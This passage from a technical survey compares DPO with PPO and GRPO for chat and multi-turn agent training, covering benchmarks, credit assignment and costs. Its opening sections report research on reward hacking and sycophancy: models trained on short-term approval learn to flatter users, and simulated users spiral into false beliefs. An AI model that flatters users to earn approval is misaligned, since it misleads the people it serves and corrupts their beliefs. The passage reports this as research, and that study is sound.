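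Farquhar and colleagues considered the risks from the systems of early 2025 limited, so they did not recommend MONA for them. They acknowledge that the method can rule out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, and that it cannot prevent reward hacking within a single step, such as flattery. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) likewise argues that a short horizon is not enough on its own, since a model can still learn a trick that is rewarded immediately.

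### Short-term approval also rewards flattery

Kirk and colleagues found this with real people and ordinary DPO. They used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated replies as they talked to chatbots. Participants in the experiment preferred the resulting model to the original. But on scales from 1 to 10, the DPO model and a personalized version together averaged 0.50 points higher for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for acting like a friend than the models without this training.

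Users rewarded both traits. After adjusting for length and other traits, Kirk and colleagues found that each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher on a 100-point scale. The increase for specific, useful detail was larger, at 4.88 points, so flattery explains only part of the preference. Still, DPO training on judgments of single turns produced flattery without any long-term goal.

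The effects can build up over a conversation. Suppose a user treats each agreeable reply as independent evidence that raises the odds of a false belief by 20%. One reply changes little, but 20 replies take the user from 50% to 97% confidence. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated 100-round conversations with a user who updates beliefs rationally but doesn't suspect flattery. The more sycophantic the chatbot was, the more often this user became confident in something false.

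One remedy is to have evaluators consider the later effects of a model's advice. *RLHS* (2025) shows them a simulated outcome before they rate the advice. In simulations and experiments with people, this produced more useful advice than immediate feedback, while satisfaction stayed high. Farquhar and colleagues object that outcome-based feedback brings back the incentive for multi-step reward hacking. They prefer to address flattery by helping overseers judge single replies more accurately.

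The disagreement is partly about whether it is easier to catch a rater misjudging a pleasant reply or a model exploiting the process that determines the outcome. It also depends on how well raters can predict a reply's consequences. The judge in Shani and colleagues' single-turn baseline had to predict these consequences, and the policies trained on its labels lost to multi-turn RLHF in 55% of comparisons using the smaller model and 82% using the larger one.

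## Long tasks with tools

An agent is a language model that acts, reads the result and acts again. It may search an online shop, edit a program and run its tests, or solve a mathematics problem by writing and running Python code. A program can often check the final result, so preference pairs are easier to make than in conversation. The developer runs the agent several times on one task and pairs a successful run with a failed one. But a run may contain dozens of actions, and the pair has only one label.

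### Pairing failures with expert runs

Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, introduced exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO), which works as follows:

1. SFT teaches the agent to imitate expert trajectories.
2. The agent attempts each training task once.
3. The method pairs each attempt with the expert's run on the same task. The run with the higher final reward becomes the chosen one, and ties are dropped.
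4. DPO trains the agent on these pairs, and the new agent can then repeat the process.

They tested Llama 2 7B Chat on three simulated environments. The agent has to buy a product that fits a description in WebShop, do school experiments such as boiling water in ScienceWorld, and do household chores in ALFWorld. The experts took an average of 4.9, 14.4 and 10.1 turns, respectively. Scores are average rewards out of 100, and unfamiliar tasks are those that differ from the training tasks.

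| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, unfamiliar | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| SFT with the agent's own successes added | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO beat the reinforcement learning baseline, PPO, in every comparison. But PPO started from the SFT agent and, on ALFWorld, ended with less than half that agent's score, so that run mainly shows that PPO failed to train. Song, Yin and colleagues blame the drop on PPO's instability and on ALFWorld's reward, which records only success or failure.

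ETO is partly online, because the current agent produces one run in each pair while the expert runs stay fixed. A second round of training helped on WebShop and ScienceWorld, but further rounds did not. On ALFWorld, the second and third rounds left the agent worse than it was after SFT. The agent kept practicing the same tasks against the same expert runs, which probably led to overfitting.

ETO also needed to start from a competent agent. Without any expert runs, the untuned model scored 17.9 on WebShop, and DPO on pairs of its own attempts lowered the score to 12.5. Training the model to imitate its own best attempts raised the score to 48.4, and DPO after that raised it to 51.2.

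### Leaving tool output out of the loss

The DPO loss should leave out tool output, because small changes in the probability of each token can add up. Suppose a failed run contains a 300-token error message and β is 0.1. If training lowers each token's log-probability by 0.05, the run's log-ratio falls by 15 and the margin grows by 1.5. The loss drops from 0.693 to 0.201, yet the agent may still write the same faulty code. Masking prevents this by removing the tool's tokens from the sum of log-ratios, while still letting the agent read them as context.

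Xiong and colleagues measured the benefit of masking on mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, online DPO scored 1.1 to 2.5 points higher with masking than without it on both GSM8K and MATH. The researchers found that bad code sometimes produced long, strange messages, and that learning to predict these could seriously damage the model's reasoning.

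They trained in three rounds, each with about 20,000 new problems. For each problem, the current model wrote 20 solutions and the previous round's model wrote 10. A check of the final answer separated right from wrong, and the method paired one random solution from each group. It first discarded solutions that ignored an error in the code and gave the right answer anyway, since the model had probably memorized it. The results for Gemma 1.1 7B were:

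| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| Multi-turn DPO, round 1 | 81.5% | 49.1% |
| Multi-turn DPO, round 2 | 82.5% | 49.7% |
| Multi-turn DPO, round 3 | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| Three rounds, current model's solutions only | 83.1% | 49.5% |
| Three rounds, same reference model throughout | 79.9% | 48.0% |

The full method replaced the reference model after every round, so the KL penalty limited how much the model changed in each round but not in total. Xiong and colleagues suspect that this worked because checking an answer is more reliable than scoring a chat reply. Including the older model's solutions also helped, because the current model's solutions became less varied as training went on.

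The baselines were SFT, imitation of correct solutions, and online versions of DPO and KTO without masking. None of them used PPO or GRPO, so the rise from 77.5% to 83.9% doesn't show how multi-turn DPO compares with reinforcement learning. The training also didn't expand the set of problems the model could solve. With more than 16 attempts at each problem, the SFT and DPO versions solved about the same share.

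The loss assumes a deterministic tool, so Xiong and colleagues say their method doesn't apply directly to agents that act in more random environments or face opponents who adapt.

### One label for every step

For each pair, DPO moves the weights in the direction

$$\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^w_t\mid s^w_t)\;-\;\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^l_t\mid s^l_t),$$

where *w* marks the chosen run and *l* the rejected one. Actions that both runs took in the same states cancel. After the runs diverge, the loss pushes down every action in the failed run with the same weight, including the good ones.

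Suppose a task has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single mistake causes failure. The agent succeeds in 36% of runs. The failed runs contain 1.6 mistakes on average, so 92% of their actions are right. Over many pairs of successful and failed runs, the errors average out, since the right action at a given step appears in every successful run and in only 92% of the failed ones. But that difference is only 8 percentage points, so learning from it takes many pairs.

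Song, Yin and colleagues acknowledge that ETO treats a failed run as though it were wrong from its first action. They also tried comparing single steps by replaying the expert's run up to some point, letting the agent choose the next action, and judging that action by the final reward. With this method, the WebShop score fell to 8.3, from 63.1 after SFT. A lower learning rate and a larger β raised it to 62.8, still no better than SFT. They suggest that the final reward was too inaccurate a measure of a single action's quality.

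### Weighting the early steps

Direct multi-turn preference optimization (DMPO), the loss that Shi, Yuan and colleagues propose, changes what the KL penalty measures. Instead of comparing the action probabilities in each state, it compares how often the policy and the reference model visit each combination of state and action. For a run of *T* steps, this occupancy measure is

$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}w_t\,P_{\pi}(s_t=s,\,a_t=a),\qquad w_t=\frac{\gamma^{t}}{1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}},$$

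where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The best occupancy measure has the same form as DPO's optimal policy:

$$d^{*}(s,a)=\frac1Z\,d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(s,a)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Ordinary DPO has a separate partition function *Z* for each state because action probabilities must add up to 1 in every state. Occupancies add up to 1 over all states and actions together, so there is only one *Z*. It still doesn't cancel between runs of different lengths, because a ten-step run contains more copies of log *Z* than a six-step run. DMPO therefore divides each run's total by its discounted length, which leaves one copy on each side, and the two cancel.

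The environment's probabilities cancel as before, which leaves the DPO loss on whole trajectories, with the log-ratio at step *t* multiplied by

$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^{t}\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^{T}}.$$

In a ten-step run with γ = 0.9, the first action has a weight of 1, the sixth 0.37 and the last 0.06. These weights depend only on position, so DMPO doesn't identify which action was the mistake. The weighting helps if the early actions matter most or if the later part of a failed run is mostly noise.

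Shi, Yuan and colleagues argue that matching occupancies also teaches an agent to return to familiar states after an error. But in a text task the state is the whole history, including the error, so the agent can't literally return to an earlier one. They acknowledge that this structure can make the best occupancy measure unattainable.

DMPO's gains over offline DPO were small. When the failed runs contained repeated actions and meaningless text, Llama 2 scored 66.6 on WebShop with DMPO and 64.1 with DPO, but on familiar ALFWorld tasks it scored only 43.3 with DMPO and 47.4 with DPO. With Mistral 7B, the two methods differed by at most 2.2 points. DMPO held up better than DPO as the failed runs became longer.

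With cleaner failed runs, DMPO beat the ETO baseline by 0.3 points on WebShop and 3.9 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks. But DMPO's ScienceWorld score of 72.4 is below the 73.8 that Song, Yin and colleagues reported for ETO. The PPO figures in the same comparison are copied from their paper, where PPO started from a stronger SFT agent, so they are weak evidence of how DMPO compares with reinforcement learning.

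### A critic that sees the answer

During training, a developer often has information that the agent won't have once deployed, such as a correct program. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to judge individual turns. In its programming task, an agent has up to ten rounds to ask a simulated user what a function should do, and then writes the function. Success is measured by ten hidden tests. In a second task, the agent designs a web page, and the simulated user describes how the page differs from a target page.

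SWEET-RL first trains a critic that reads the reference solution as well as the conversation. The critic learns from comparisons of whole runs, using a loss like DPO's. For programming, its score for a turn is the average log-ratio of the turn's tokens. The agent then writes 16 candidate replies at each turn of the stored conversations, and the critic ranks them. The method picks a chosen reply at random from the top half and a rejected reply from the bottom half, then trains the agent on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss. Both replies follow the same history, so the partition function cancels.

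The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | Programming: passed all tests | Web design: win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| SFT on successful runs | 28.2% | 38.6% |
| Offline DPO on whole runs | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the reference solution | 31.2% | Not reported |

SWEET-RL's gain over offline DPO depended on the hidden information. Without it, comparing fresh replies turn by turn did worse than giving each whole run one label. The critic also needed enough data, and SWEET-RL did worse than offline DPO with only 3,000 training runs.

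A critic with a separate output layer led to a success rate of only 36.2%. On chat data, by contrast, separate reward models did better than implicit rewards.

Zhou and colleagues left out PPO and other methods that need new interactions, because conversations with real people are expensive to collect. They therefore compared two ways of using stored runs and didn't test DPO against reinforcement learning.

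### When the rejected run is not wrong

*Stability of Preference Alignment for Multi-Turn Control with LLM Policies*, a 2025 workshop paper, makes that comparison on two control tasks, grid navigation and a racing task with shared control. It tested DPO and a related loss called contrastive preference optimization (CPO), as well as GRPO with and without an added term for imitating demonstrations.

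DPO and CPO risked making the policy worse when the data had no valid negatives, meaning rejected examples that were actually bad. They also struggled to recover several ways of doing the same task. The two problems may be related. If a driver can pass an obstacle on either side, a pair that labels one side as rejected teaches the policy to avoid a good route. Adding the imitation term to GRPO made it more robust in some settings. The paper concludes when each method becomes unstable, but doesn't claim that GRPO is always better.

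### Comparing matched steps

In *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (September 2026), Truong, Pandey and colleagues split the preference between two runs into comparisons of similar steps. They trained the planner of an agent that can search the web and run Python. The current policy made four attempts at each question. Each attempt earned a score for a correct answer, minus small penalties for tool calls and length, and the best and worst attempts formed a pair.

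The method then matches steps between the two attempts by comparing the action, the tool and the words in the agent's memory. It keeps the matches in chronological order and applies the DPO loss to each matched pair of steps as well as to the whole trajectories. Finally, focal weighting multiplies each pair's loss by (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability the model already gives to the correct preference. This is meant to stop common, easy decisions from dominating training.

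The baselines included online DPO and reinforcement learning. Flow-GRPO is a version of GRPO that assigns the final reward to every turn. Bamboogle and 2Wiki contain questions that require several searches, GAIA contains general assistant tasks, and AIME24 contains competition mathematics problems. All the figures are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Training | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | GAIA | AIME24 |
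|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4% | 60.0% | 17.2% | 16.7% |
| Online DPO on whole trajectories | 61.6% | 61.5% | 21.3% | 30.0% |
| Flow-GRPO | 69.6% | 77.2% | 33.1% | 40.0% |
| Online DPO with matched steps | 76.0% | 76.0% | 36.2% | 43.3% |
| Online DPO with matched steps and focal weighting | 81.6% | 81.5% | 41.7% | 50.0% |

With one label for each trajectory, DPO scored 8 to 16 points lower than reinforcement learning, even though it used fresh samples. DPO with matched steps closed the gap. Its 3.3-point lead on AIME24 amounts to one problem, since the test has only 30, but its improvement over whole-trajectory DPO was large on every test.

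The matching is approximate because two similar steps usually follow different histories. Their partition functions therefore differ, and the comparison can favor the wrong action. The explanation for focal weighting is also doubtful. With the paper's β of 0.001, a log-ratio difference of 100 gives a *p* of only 52.5%. In that range, the weight is nearly the same for easy and hard pairs and acts much like a lower learning rate.

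Truong and colleagues also prove that GRPO and DPO are more similar than they look. With right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping, GRPO's update is an average of the same differences between successful and failed trajectories that appear in DPO's, with different positive weights. The theorem assumes that the current policy generated the trajectories, so it doesn't support their conclusion that DPO avoids repeated sampling from the policy. Their own method samples four new trajectories for each question.

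GRPO has the same difficulty assigning credit, because it gives every action in a run the same signal. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined a critic's value estimates in 2,048 runs of a search agent. In the median run, differences between turns, rather than within them, accounted for 89.5% of the variation in estimated value. Their reinforcement learning method therefore assigns credit to turns first and then adjusts it for individual tokens. It outperformed other reinforcement learning methods but was not compared with DPO. The large share of variation between turns suggests that turns are a sensible unit for preference pairs too.

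Developers can compare two actions from exactly the same point if they can return the environment to an earlier state. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) uses such environments to build 1,150 pairs of different actions. The method continues both runs to the end to decide which action was better, but includes only the turns that differ in the DPO loss. The loss therefore doesn't penalize the later steps of the worse run, though a label based on one continuation can still reflect luck.

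Comparing whole trajectories suits some goals. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) used DPO to discourage unnecessary tool calls, preferring runs with zero or one call to runs with many on the same prompt. Every extra call contributes to the behavior being discouraged, so it matters less that the label applies to the whole run rather than to individual calls.

### What developers use in 2026

Published accounts from 2026 describe reinforcement learning as the main method of training for long agent tasks, usually after SFT. Nvidia trained Nemotron-3-Super for such tasks with SFT, reinforcement learning on complete tasks, and a method that needs less compute because it reuses the SFT trajectories for reinforcement learning. *PivotRL* (2026), which introduces this last method, reports an average gain of 14.1 points over the base model across four kinds of agent task, compared with 9.9 points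 for SFT. The paper doesn't list DPO among the main methods of training for long agent tasks.

*Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on a model that does research with search tools, describes a DPO stage that prepares the model for reinforcement learning. The two examples in each pair share the same history up to an important decision and then differ, for example in whether the model searches before answering. The developers used this stage to correct specific faults, including failing to call available tools and inventing sources. In *Davinci-Tool*, DPO is the last stage, after SFT.

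Research on agents shows a similar pattern. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a move from SFT alone to SFT followed by reinforcement learning with rewards from the environment. *MLExpert* (2026) reviews recent systems, most of which use reinforcement learning. One adds on-policy distillation, in which teacher models guide a student on the student's own output. These sources don't cover every developer, but they suggest that on long tasks DPO now supplements reinforcement learning more often than it replaces it.

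### Whether planning increases the value of fresh samples

If Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis is right, online training should have a larger advantage on tasks that require more planning, because a finished plan is often much easier to check than to produce. Agent tasks seem like a good test of this, since a program can check the result of a long series of decisions.

The existing experiments don't settle whether the prediction is right. In Xiong and colleagues' work, the second and third rounds of sampling added 2.4 points on GSM8K and 2.1 on MATH, although MATH is the harder test. Those rounds also used new problems and a new reference model, so the gains don't measure the effect of fresh samples alone. ETO's extra round helped on the tasks with the fewest and the most turns but not on ALFWorld, which lies between them. PPO beat SFT only on WebShop, the shortest task. That is the opposite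 of the prediction, but it is weak evidence because PPO failed on ALFWorld.

Flow-GRPO's large lead over whole-trajectory DPO is better evidence of a problem with assigning credit than for the prediction, because both methods used fresh samples. The training runs also lasted at most three turns, so they involved little long-range planning.

A proper test would train the same agent with the same DPO loss on fixed and on fresh trajectories, using the same checker for both. It would repeat this comparison on tasks that differ only in the number of decisions, and could use Swamy and colleagues' maze example with mazes of increasing size. If the hypothesis is right, the performance gap between the two kinds of training should widen as the mazes grow.

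## Where DPO has lost to RLHF and where it has matched it

Reinforcement learning dominates training for long agent tasks, but DPO has been more competitive on tasks that end with a single response. Some published comparisons on these tasks favor DPO and others favor reinforcement learning. The results differ partly because of how carefully researchers tuned each method and partly because of the data they used.

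### Sentiment and summaries

In the 2023 paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues tested it on three tasks, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. They reported that offline DPO beat PPO at controlling sentiment and matched or beat it at summarization and single-turn dialogue.

In the sentiment task, GPT-2 Large completed film reviews, and a classifier that rated how positive they were supplied the true reward. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence from the reference model. It also beat PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. The optimum of the RLHF objective has the highest reward possible at a given KL divergence, so that version of PPO must have fallen short of the optimum. DPO was easier to optimize here, but the result doesn't show a flaw in the RLHF objective.

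For summarization, both methods started from the same version of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and GPT-4 compared their summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. At a sampling temperature of 0, where a model always writes its most likely next token, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. PPO did best at this temperature. At high temperatures, its win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. DPO also led by 36% to 26% on news articles, which neither model had seen in training.

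Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when the prompt asked it to consider conciseness, but only 47% of the time when the prompt asked only which summary covered the important points better. Rafailov and colleagues used the prompt that mentioned conciseness for their main results because it matched human judgments better. Still, adding that one instruction moved the result by 7 points, more than the 4 points that separated DPO from PPO in the main test.

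### Dialogue

The 2023 dialogue test had no working PPO model to compare DPO with. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public model that others had trained with PPO on HH-RLHF, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. They instead compared DPO with a fine-tuned Pythia model that wrote 128 replies to each prompt, keeping the reply that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well or better with one reply per prompt. They call the 128-reply method a rough proxy for PPO, so the test is weak evidence of how DPO compares with a well-trained PPO policy.

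In 2024, Xu and colleagues made the missing comparison by training Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with PPO, offline DPO and iterated DPO. In iterated DPO, the policy generates new responses, a reward model labels them, and training repeats. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. In a separate evaluation, four people judged each pair. The figures are out of 100.

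| PPO against | Judge | PPO wins | Ties | PPO loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | GPT-4 | 42 | 28 | 30 |
| Offline DPO | People | 45 | 26 | 29 |
| Iterated DPO | GPT-4 | 36 | 36 | 28 |
| Iterated DPO | People | 38 | 29 | 33 |

PPO led in every comparison, but not by much. GPT-4 judged only 100 prompts, and if PPO and offline DPO were equally good, a gap of 12 or more wins would still appear by chance about one time in five. A reward model not used in training ranked the methods in the same order, with average scores of 0.718 for PPO, 0.678 for iterated DPO, 0.611 for offline DPO and 0.532 for the SFT model. Iterating DPO closed more than half of the gap between offline DPO and PPO.

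On SafeRLHF, iterating DPO closed its gap with PPO in safety but not in helpfulness. After four rounds, iterated DPO reached a safety rate of 99.9%, about the same as PPO's 99.5%. Its helpfulness score was −2.96, compared with +1.69 for PPO.

Zeng and colleagues cite the score of 42 to 30 in their October 2026 tutorial, where they conclude that reinforcement learning appears to be a necessary step for getting the most out of a language model. One comparison over 100 prompts with a 2023 model is weak support for that conclusion. But in a newer test on the same dataset, He and colleagues (2026) found that offline DPO's win rate against the SFT model was about 3 points higher than PPO's.

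### Programming

PPO's largest wins over DPO came in competitive programming, where test cases can check the model's code. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama models on two datasets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContests. In PPO training, the model received a reward of 10 if its program passed every test and 0 otherwise.

On APPS, the scores are the share of problems solved by at least one of five programs. On CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs for each problem. These were filtered using the public examples in the problem statement, and ten were then run on the hidden tests.

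| Test | Parameters | SFT | Offline DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory | 7 billion | 30.0% | Not reported | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| APPS, introductory | 13 billion | 33.7% | Not reported | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| APPS, introductory | 34 billion | 38.6% | Not reported | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition level | 34 billion | 3.9% | Not reported | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests | 34 billion | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

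PPO performed better relative to SFT as model size increased. At 7 billion parameters it did slightly worse than SFT, but at 34 billion it more than doubled SFT's score on the hardest APPS problems. It also beat AlphaCode, a 41-billion-parameter system built for programming contests, which scored 16.4% on CodeContests. Iterated DPO did worse than SFT in every comparison.

### Why DPO scored zero on CodeContests

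A score of zero is surprising for a method that starts from a model able to solve 15% of the problems. Wrong labels are an unlikely cause, because the dataset records which programs are correct.

The source of the programs is a more likely explanation. For offline DPO, Xu and colleagues paired correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, none of them written by the policy. Another of their experiments suggests that such a mismatch can greatly affect DPO. A 13-billion-parameter model trained with DPO solved 12.8% of APPS problems when the reference model had first learned to imitate the dataset's solutions, but only 0.24% when the reference was the original pretrained model. The same change lowered PPO's result only from 15.1% to 13.8%.

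Iterated DPO was meant to fix the mismatch but may have done so only partly. On APPS, Xu and colleagues had the model write five programs for each problem and used tests to label them. If none was correct, they used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response. On CodeContests, which is harder, the SFT model solved only 0.9% of problems with ten attempts at each. If they used the same method there, most pairs would have paired a dataset solution with one of the model's own programs. A policy can fit such pairs by moving away from its own style, without learning what makes a program correct. Xu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

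Tuning mattered a great deal for PPO. With a batch size of 64 and none of the later improvements, PPO lowered the 34-billion-parameter model's score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, far below iterated DPO. Three changes turned this around:

| PPO version | APPS, introductory |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 18.0% |
| With normalized advantages | 38.1% |
| With a larger batch as well | 42.3% |
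| With a slowly updated reference model as well | 44.4% |

An advantage is PPO's estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected. Normalizing puts these estimates on a common scale within each batch. The last change gradually updates the reference model toward the policy, so that the KL penalty doesn't hold the policy close to its starting point.

Xu and colleagues gave DPO less attention. They tried several batch sizes and found that varying β between 0.05 and 0.2 made almost no difference on APPS. They reported no test of an SFT term, which can keep correct programs from losing probability. After one pass through the data, the DPO model wrote many meaningless snippets of code. Likelihood displacement could cause this, but they didn't report the probabilities that would confirm it.

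They also describe picking the checkpoint with the best validation score only for PPO. If DPO started from the SFT model, an early enough checkpoint would have scored close to 15%. DPO's score of zero therefore shows how much damage one pass of badly matched training can do, not the best DPO can achieve. But bad luck in a single run can't explain why iterated DPO also did worse than SFT on APPS at all three model sizes.

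The exact reward doesn't explain why iterated DPO lost either, since its pairs were labeled using the same kind of tests. But it does limit what we can conclude about RLHF from these experiments. PPO used an almost perfect reward instead of a learned reward model, so it avoided the errors that such a model makes on new responses.

### The same pairs for both methods

A fairer test of DPO against RLHF uses the same human or AI judgments for both. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, did this with Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2. They trained it with offline DPO on five preference datasets, cut to at most 60,908 pairs each. For PPO, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs and used the same prompts. They grouped 11 benchmarks by skill and averaged the scores in each group. The table gives PPO's score minus DPO's.

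| Skill | Average over five datasets | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 | +0.5 | +6.6 |
| Safety | +2.3 | −0.7 | +12.1 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 | −1.0 | +5.4 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 | −1.1 | +1.6 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.7 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 | −8.0 | +2.2 |
| All skills | +0.7 | +0.1 | +1.2 |

PPO had a higher overall average than DPO on all five datasets, and the difference was statistically significant. Coding was the only skill in which PPO led on every dataset. Xu and colleagues also found PPO ahead, but the gap here is much smaller, and this time PPO relied on a learned reward model.

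PPO's lead in safety comes from one dataset, which consists of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots. Training on these votes lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic replies. PPO did better because it picked up less of this harmful preference. On the other four datasets, PPO averaged 0.2 points below DPO in safety.

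PPO may have improved reasoning because its models were far more likely to work through mathematics problems step by step, even without examples that did so. PPO's average loss in truthfulness depends heavily on the Nectar dataset, where it scored 8 points below DPO. On UltraFeedback, the best of the five datasets, PPO scored higher than DPO in truthfulness too.

Ivison and colleagues also searched a wider range of DPO settings than Xu and colleagues did. They tried β values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and found that 0.01 worked best, whereas Xu and colleagues tested no value below 0.05. Better settings may be one reason why DPO came closer to PPO in Ivison and colleagues' study, although the models and tasks also differed.

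### Data against algorithm

In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, the choice of data mattered more than the choice between DPO and PPO. They trained the same model with DPO on 14 datasets, and its average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 after SFT alone. On the five datasets used for both methods, the gap between the best and worst dataset was 6.3 points with either method. Switching from DPO to PPO on the same dataset raised the score by at most 1.2 points.

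A developer using DPO on good data could do better than one using PPO on worse data. DPO on UltraFeedback averaged 61.0, while PPO's best result on any of the other four datasets was 58.7. Small labeling details also mattered as much as the choice of algorithm. UltraFeedback gives each response an overall rating and separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness. Choosing the better response by the average of the separate ratings, rather than the overall rating, raised DPO's score by 0.7, which equals PPO's average lead over DPO.

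This comparison somewhat overstates the importance of data relative to the algorithm, because it takes the best and worst of several datasets but compares only two algorithms. PPO can also be improved in ways that DPO can't, such as by using a reward model larger than the policy. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on GSM8K from 53% to 58%, though the average over all benchmarks rose only from 62.2 to 62.8.

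PPO can also train on prompts that have no preference pairs. With the larger reward model and the prompts from GSM8K's training set, accuracy on GSM8K reached 62%, compared with 46% after SFT. But a broader mix of prompts, with extra mathematics and coding questions, slightly lowered the overall average. The same mix did much more harm when Ivison and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3 8B:

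| Training of Llama 3 8B | Average over all skills |
|---|---|
| SFT | 61.3 |
| DPO | 64.1 |
| PPO, 8-billion-parameter reward model | 64.9 |
| PPO, 70-billion-parameter reward model | 65.8 |
| PPO, 70-billion-parameter reward model, mixed prompts | 58.9 |

PPO produced both the best and the worst model, so a test of only the last configuration would have made DPO look clearly superior.

### School mathematics at several sizes

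Model size can also change the ranking. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes in one software framework, so that differences in code couldn't affect the results. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at GSM8K's training problems. SGRPO is a version of GRPO. The figures are accuracy on GSM8K.

| Training | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
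|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | Not tested |

DPO was slightly ahead of reinforcement learning at the smallest size and 8.9 points behind at the next. Li didn't test reinforcement learning on the larger models, so this experiment can't settle whether its lead would have lasted. Other rankings did reverse as models grew. SimPO, the DPO variant without a reference model, went from the worst of the preference methods at 1.5 billion parameters to the best of all methods tested at 7 billion, with 85.8%.

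The lead at 1.5 billion parameters also didn't carry over to other tests. Five methods, including SGRPO, finished within 0.54 points of each other on MATH, and the spread on three tests of general reasoning was 0.47 points. Li suggests that the choice of algorithm matters most when a benchmark is strict about the format of answers. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% on GSM8K under strict marking and 62.9% when the marking program looked for the answer more flexibly, so a method can gain many points by teaching a model to present its answers correctly.

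The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm mattered more than the choice between SGRPO and DPO. At 1.5 billion parameters, two other versions of GRPO scored 39.6% and 5.2%. Li treats the 5.2% run as a failure. Both scores come from checkpoints taken after one pass through the data.

Results since 2025 on instruction following are equally mixed, and neither DPO nor GRPO wins reliably across models, data and judges. Online DPO beat GRPO on AlpacaEval in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, but GRPO beat offline DPO on the same test in He and colleagues' experiments.

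### Cost and stability

Even where PPO wins, developers have to decide whether the gain justifies the extra memory. PPO can require four networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. DPO requires only the first two. Since the reference model never changes, developers can compute its probabilities for every pair before training and then remove it. Lambert says this cuts peak memory use by about half. A network with 13 billion parameters takes 26 GB at two bytes per parameter, so four take 104 GB. Training needs further memory for each network that it updates.

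PPO is also slower than DPO because the policy has to generate new responses during training. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, generation took more than 95% of PPO's training time. Training the 13-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback took 9 hours with DPO and three days with PPO, plus about 10 hours to train PPO's reward model. In total, PPO took roughly nine times as long and scored 1.2 points higher on that dataset.

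Generating responses in larger batches cut PPO's time from 60 hours to 12, but lowered its average score from 61.7 to 61.1, almost the same as DPO's 61.0. The slower run used the same setup that had scored 62.2 in the main comparison, so two runs of that setup differed by half a point, which is not much smaller than PPO's average lead over DPO.

Newer reinforcement learning methods have narrowed the gap in compute between RLHF and DPO. GRPO needs no critic, and in He and colleagues' experiments it used about half as much GPU time as PPO, though still more than offline DPO. It can also require more GPUs at once than DPO. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) ran GRPO on four H100 GPUs and DPO on one, where three passes over the data took about 33 hours.

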